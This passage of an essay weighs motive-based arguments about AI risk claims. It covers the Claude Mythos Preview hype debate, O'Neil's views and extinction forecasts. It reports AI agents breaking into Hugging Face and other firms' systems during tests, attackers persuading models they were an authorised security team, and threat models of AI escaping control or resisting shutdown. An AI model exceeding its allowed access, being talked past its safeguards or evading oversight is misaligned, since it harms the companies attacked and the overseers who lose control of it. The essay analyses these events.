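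Other researchers rate ordinary judgement more highly. *Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) examines the argument that a policy must be bad because Hitler favoured it. This argument can have some force in probability terms, though logic textbooks tend to call it a plain fallacy. Hitler's support is evidence against a policy if he was more likely to support bad policies of that kind than good ones. His support for a road-building plan is no evidence either way if he would have backed a good plan as readily as a bad one.

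Across three experiments, Harris and colleagues found that people took such considerations into account. The researchers also used each participant's stated probabilities to calculate what that person should conclude, and reported that the results favoured the Bayesian account. They did not adjust the model to fit the answers, which makes the agreement more impressive. The participants could still have been wrong about Hitler, since a person can reason correctly from a poor estimate.

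*Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* reports a similar result for personal attacks in general. Its experiment measured how far people changed their beliefs and found that this was extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant evidence. According to the paper, jurors probably could not stop responding this way in court. Hahn, Harris and Corner explain in *Argument Content and Argument Source* why they might not need to. A source's reliability intuitively affects how strong an argument is. Traditional accounts of good argument ignore it, but the Bayesian approach can take account of both content and source.

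These findings are compatible with those of Barnes and colleagues, because people may be good at telling whether a motive is relevant and still give it too much weight, particularly if nobody tells them how often scientists with such a motive turn out to be wrong. None of these experiments was about AI, where listeners have often already chosen a side.

### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

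On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It said the model was too risky to release widely, and gave it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, the first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before the public heard of them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* accepted safety as the reason for the limited release and called for urgent action from policymakers.

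Anthropic's claims about Mythos alarmed people in finance. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026) reports that the company described Mythos as the first AI system that could cripple parts of the internet, including major financial institutions. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's leaders to a meeting about it.

The charge of hype came just as quickly. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes someone who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". This person complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that nobody had made clear how much people had helped it, but didn't doubt all the results. Marcus, usually a critic of such claims, points out that AI doesn't have to match human intelligence to do harm.

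In April, a listener who had only the announcement to go on had little reason to change her mind. A company frightened by its model would have held it back, but so might one that wanted to look formidable before going public. Restricting the model lost Anthropic some sales, which suggests it was sincere, but the restriction also brought publicity and the gratitude of some very large customers.

The complaint that nobody outside could check the model was reasonable, but it soon went out of date. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model and published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos did better than earlier models at challenges that involve breaking in to find hidden text, and much better at simulated multi-step attacks. The institute called it a step up at a time when such abilities were already improving rapidly. However, as Tom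 Quinn reported for the technology site Digit, the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and separated the two abilities that Anthropic had mentioned together. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit known flaws. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. In one of the British institute's simulated attacks, Mythos succeeded completely in three of ten attempts, and no other model had succeeded.

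The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but so could the up to $100 million in usage credits that Project Glasswing offered, since older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, including by several AI scanners, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Users elsewhere reported fewer false alarms than before, which saves a lot of checking.

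Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws, that its advantage in finding them was unclear, and that its abilities weren't just "hype". Anthropic had the same motive to exaggerate both abilities, so considering its motives couldn't have shown which of the two claims would hold up. The more dramatic claim, that Mythos could cripple parts of the internet, remained unproved.

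The sceptics deserve the same treatment. Some had said that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos at hacking. Epoch AI found that some of the published scores belonged to an early version of Mythos, which really was close to GPT-5.5, and that both models were near the maximum score on several of the benchmarks. This explains the sceptics' claim without the envy or hostility that a defender of Anthropic could easily have blamed. Critics had also accused Rob Wiblin, a podcaster, of being too alarmist about Mythos. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he said he was "50/50" on the answer and defended himself partly by questioning the benchmarks his critics relied on.

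### What people expected in 2017

O'Neil and Alexander gave no dates or probabilities in 2017, so nobody can score them as forecasters. In his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander said he didn't know whether the future would be better or worse than the past, but felt fairly sure it would be grander. O'Neil had said only that existential risks were unlikely.

The first commenter under Alexander's post, OpaqueLotTaxi, was braver and predicted that people would build AIs like those in science fiction but use them mainly for entertainment, or as secretaries that turned ordinary language into database queries. The really useful systems would prove theorems and solve optimisation problems. They would improve dramatically and then level off, and they wouldn't be agents with a model of the world. There might be "a few dangerous mishaps" where the two kinds of system mixed, and then regulation to keep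 them apart.

Some of this was impressive, since people now use ordinary language to get at more powerful software tools, and AI has become very good at proving theorems. But the separation never happened, because the same general models hold conversations, prove theorems and act as agents. A reader called Doctor Mist saw how it might fail and suggested in reply that an AI assigned to explain and direct a powerful system might decide it could do this better by taking over the system's work.

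The mishaps came in the summer of 2026. Testers tried Mythos on hacking tasks, some of which no AI model could complete before April 2025, according to Scientific American. By July, OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face during a test. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* says that hundreds of them coordinated the attack in pursuit of a testing goal. The agents got into the company's internal systems. But Hugging Face said in a statement, quoted in The Western Journal's *AI-Powered Cyber Attacks Could Soon Devastate the Banking System*, that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking benchmarks and their solutions.

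OpenAI wasn't the only company with this problem. The same article reports that Anthropic's models escaped a test in July and got into three companies' systems, and that Meta's models hacked the AI firm Irregular during a security test on 5 August. Irregular blamed the same testing-environment fault as in Anthropic's case.

These incidents partly bear out the 2017 worriers' fear that capable systems would pursue the goals developers gave them in ways the developers hadn't intended. They also fit O'Neil's long-standing complaint about powerful software that nobody in particular is responsible for. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) roughly takes her side, arguing that the agents never left their handlers' control, and that the handlers had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. But if hundreds of agents can attack another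 company while nobody is watching, "control" means only that somebody could have stopped them. The carelessness and the unintended behaviour were both real, and a safer test would have had to address both.

### What O'Neil thinks now

O'Neil is still a worried sceptic, but a more interesting one than before. She may not have known of the Hugging Face attack when she recorded her SuperDataScience interview, *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*. OpenAI confirmed the attack on 21 July 2026, and *AI Skeptics (Casino Journalism) and SuperDataScience* (O'Neil, 2026) dates the recording to a couple of weeks before 28 July.

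Asked whether AI would soon do all the work that people do on computers, she said this was far beyond anything she found plausible. She asked whether you would go to a restaurant because of a wonderful review written by AI. This is a good argument about restaurant reviews, since a machine hasn't eaten the food, but a poor one about programming or hacking, where someone can check whether the result works.

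She finds an algorithm terrifying when it is secret, nobody answers for its mistakes and people can't avoid it. It needn't be complicated. Her worst example was still the crime-risk score, which may be only a questionnaire with the points added up. She said it was still sending people to prison for crimes they hadn't committed. Nothing in the last nine years has given her reason to change her mind on this subject, and progress in AI doesn't address her objection.

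In the interview, she also focused more on incentives and less on types of people, as the 2017 commenter had wanted. She said that billionaires become selfish because everybody around them agrees with everything they say, and that the system would be easier to fix if it had villains. But she still partly relied on types of people, suggesting that technology's leaders had read dystopian science fiction when they were young and thought it was cool.

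On 16 September O'Neil finally gave an argument about extinction itself. *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (O'Neil, 2026) says that doomsday scenarios all begin with people comfortably handing their finances, power grids or weapons to AI agents that seem obedient. She doesn't believe this will happen, because agents scheme, hack and make stupid mistakes, so people don't trust them. She cites the protests against data centres as evidence of this distrust. She also argues that agents can't leave the internet and physically attack anyone, because they have no bodies.

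Alexander complained in 2017 that O'Neil offered no reason to think a catastrophe unlikely. This argument is such a reason, and readers can examine it without knowing anything about her. Its weakness is that agents can take what people don't give them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission to be there, and two days later she wrote in *Oh look, banks are being hacked by AI* (listed under O'Neil) that AI is "really really good at hacking into systems". She also worried in that post that Mastercard had joined Visa in letting AI agents shop for people, which is a small example of the trust she had said people wouldn't give.

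The point about fists is stronger, because an agent that wanted to kill everyone would need laboratories, weapons or people willing to help it. But money can buy help, and O'Neil expects agents working for criminals to empty bank accounts on a large scale.

She herself thinks that within two years criminal AI will have overrun the internet, so banks will have disconnected from it and customers will again walk to a branch for cash. She expects power grids to disconnect too. One reader replied by citing Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer virus that attacked Iranian uranium plants even though the plants weren't online.

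The first half of her forecast, that criminals would send agents against banks, has some support. In October the security firm Straiker said that attackers had used Claude, Grok and Kimi against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* explains that this figure counts targets rather than successful attacks, and that nobody has confirmed the findings for all of them. The attackers reportedly persuaded the models that they were an authorised security team, and used ordinary attack code when the models refused. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, has told the G20 countries that hacking is the most immediate danger advanced AI poses to the financial system. None of this shows that banks are about to disconnect themselves, which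 would be very expensive, but her forecast runs until September 2028.

O'Neil's essay wrongly accused the safety people at the AI companies of not admitting they had invented a tool that could take down the internet. Anthropic had given almost exactly that warning about Mythos five months earlier, and its critics had called the warning hype. O'Neil and Anthropic now largely agree about this danger, despite their very different motives.

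### What the record leaves open

Arguments about motive intensified again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at the company, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%. Many critics on the left replied that the companies were just trying to frighten people. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* shares much of their suspicion but argues that this answer is too easy, because it suits what they already believed. Big Technology argues that the warnings were terrible marketing for companies that needed rapid growth and were about to sell shares. It says the warnings were good for the careers of the people who gave them, but that this doesn't make the warnings false.

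Both articles make a better objection, that the percentages are guesses. Talking Points Memo reports Marcus's view that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. Someone who understands how to train a model, for example, may know little about spreading a disease. A lack of knowledge weakens a person's testimony as much as a bad motive would.

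The Los Angeles Times quotes a similar objection from Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who studies the security risks of new technology. He considers such forecasts closer to prophecies because they depend on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that anyone attempting it would face serious obstacles and that all three routes required human action. This is less reassuring if a future AI could get people to act for it by paying or deceiving them.

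The incidents of 2026 cannot settle whether AI will one day escape human control for good. Agents are more likely to break out of badly designed tests if it will, but they are also fairly likely to do so if engineers will fix the problem. Suppose such incidents had an 80% chance of occurring by now in the first case and a 40% chance in the second. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who had put the chance of losing control at 10% should move to about 18%, and someone who had put it at 1% should move to about 2%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of about nine.

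Waiting won't help much with claims about extinction either. If one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%, human survival to 2036 is only 1.1 times as likely on the second forecast as on the first. If humanity does go extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. More limited claims are easier to test. Researchers can find out whether AI agents resist being switched off, whether they can earn and spend money without their owners noticing, and whether they can get a working biological design past the people who would have to make it.
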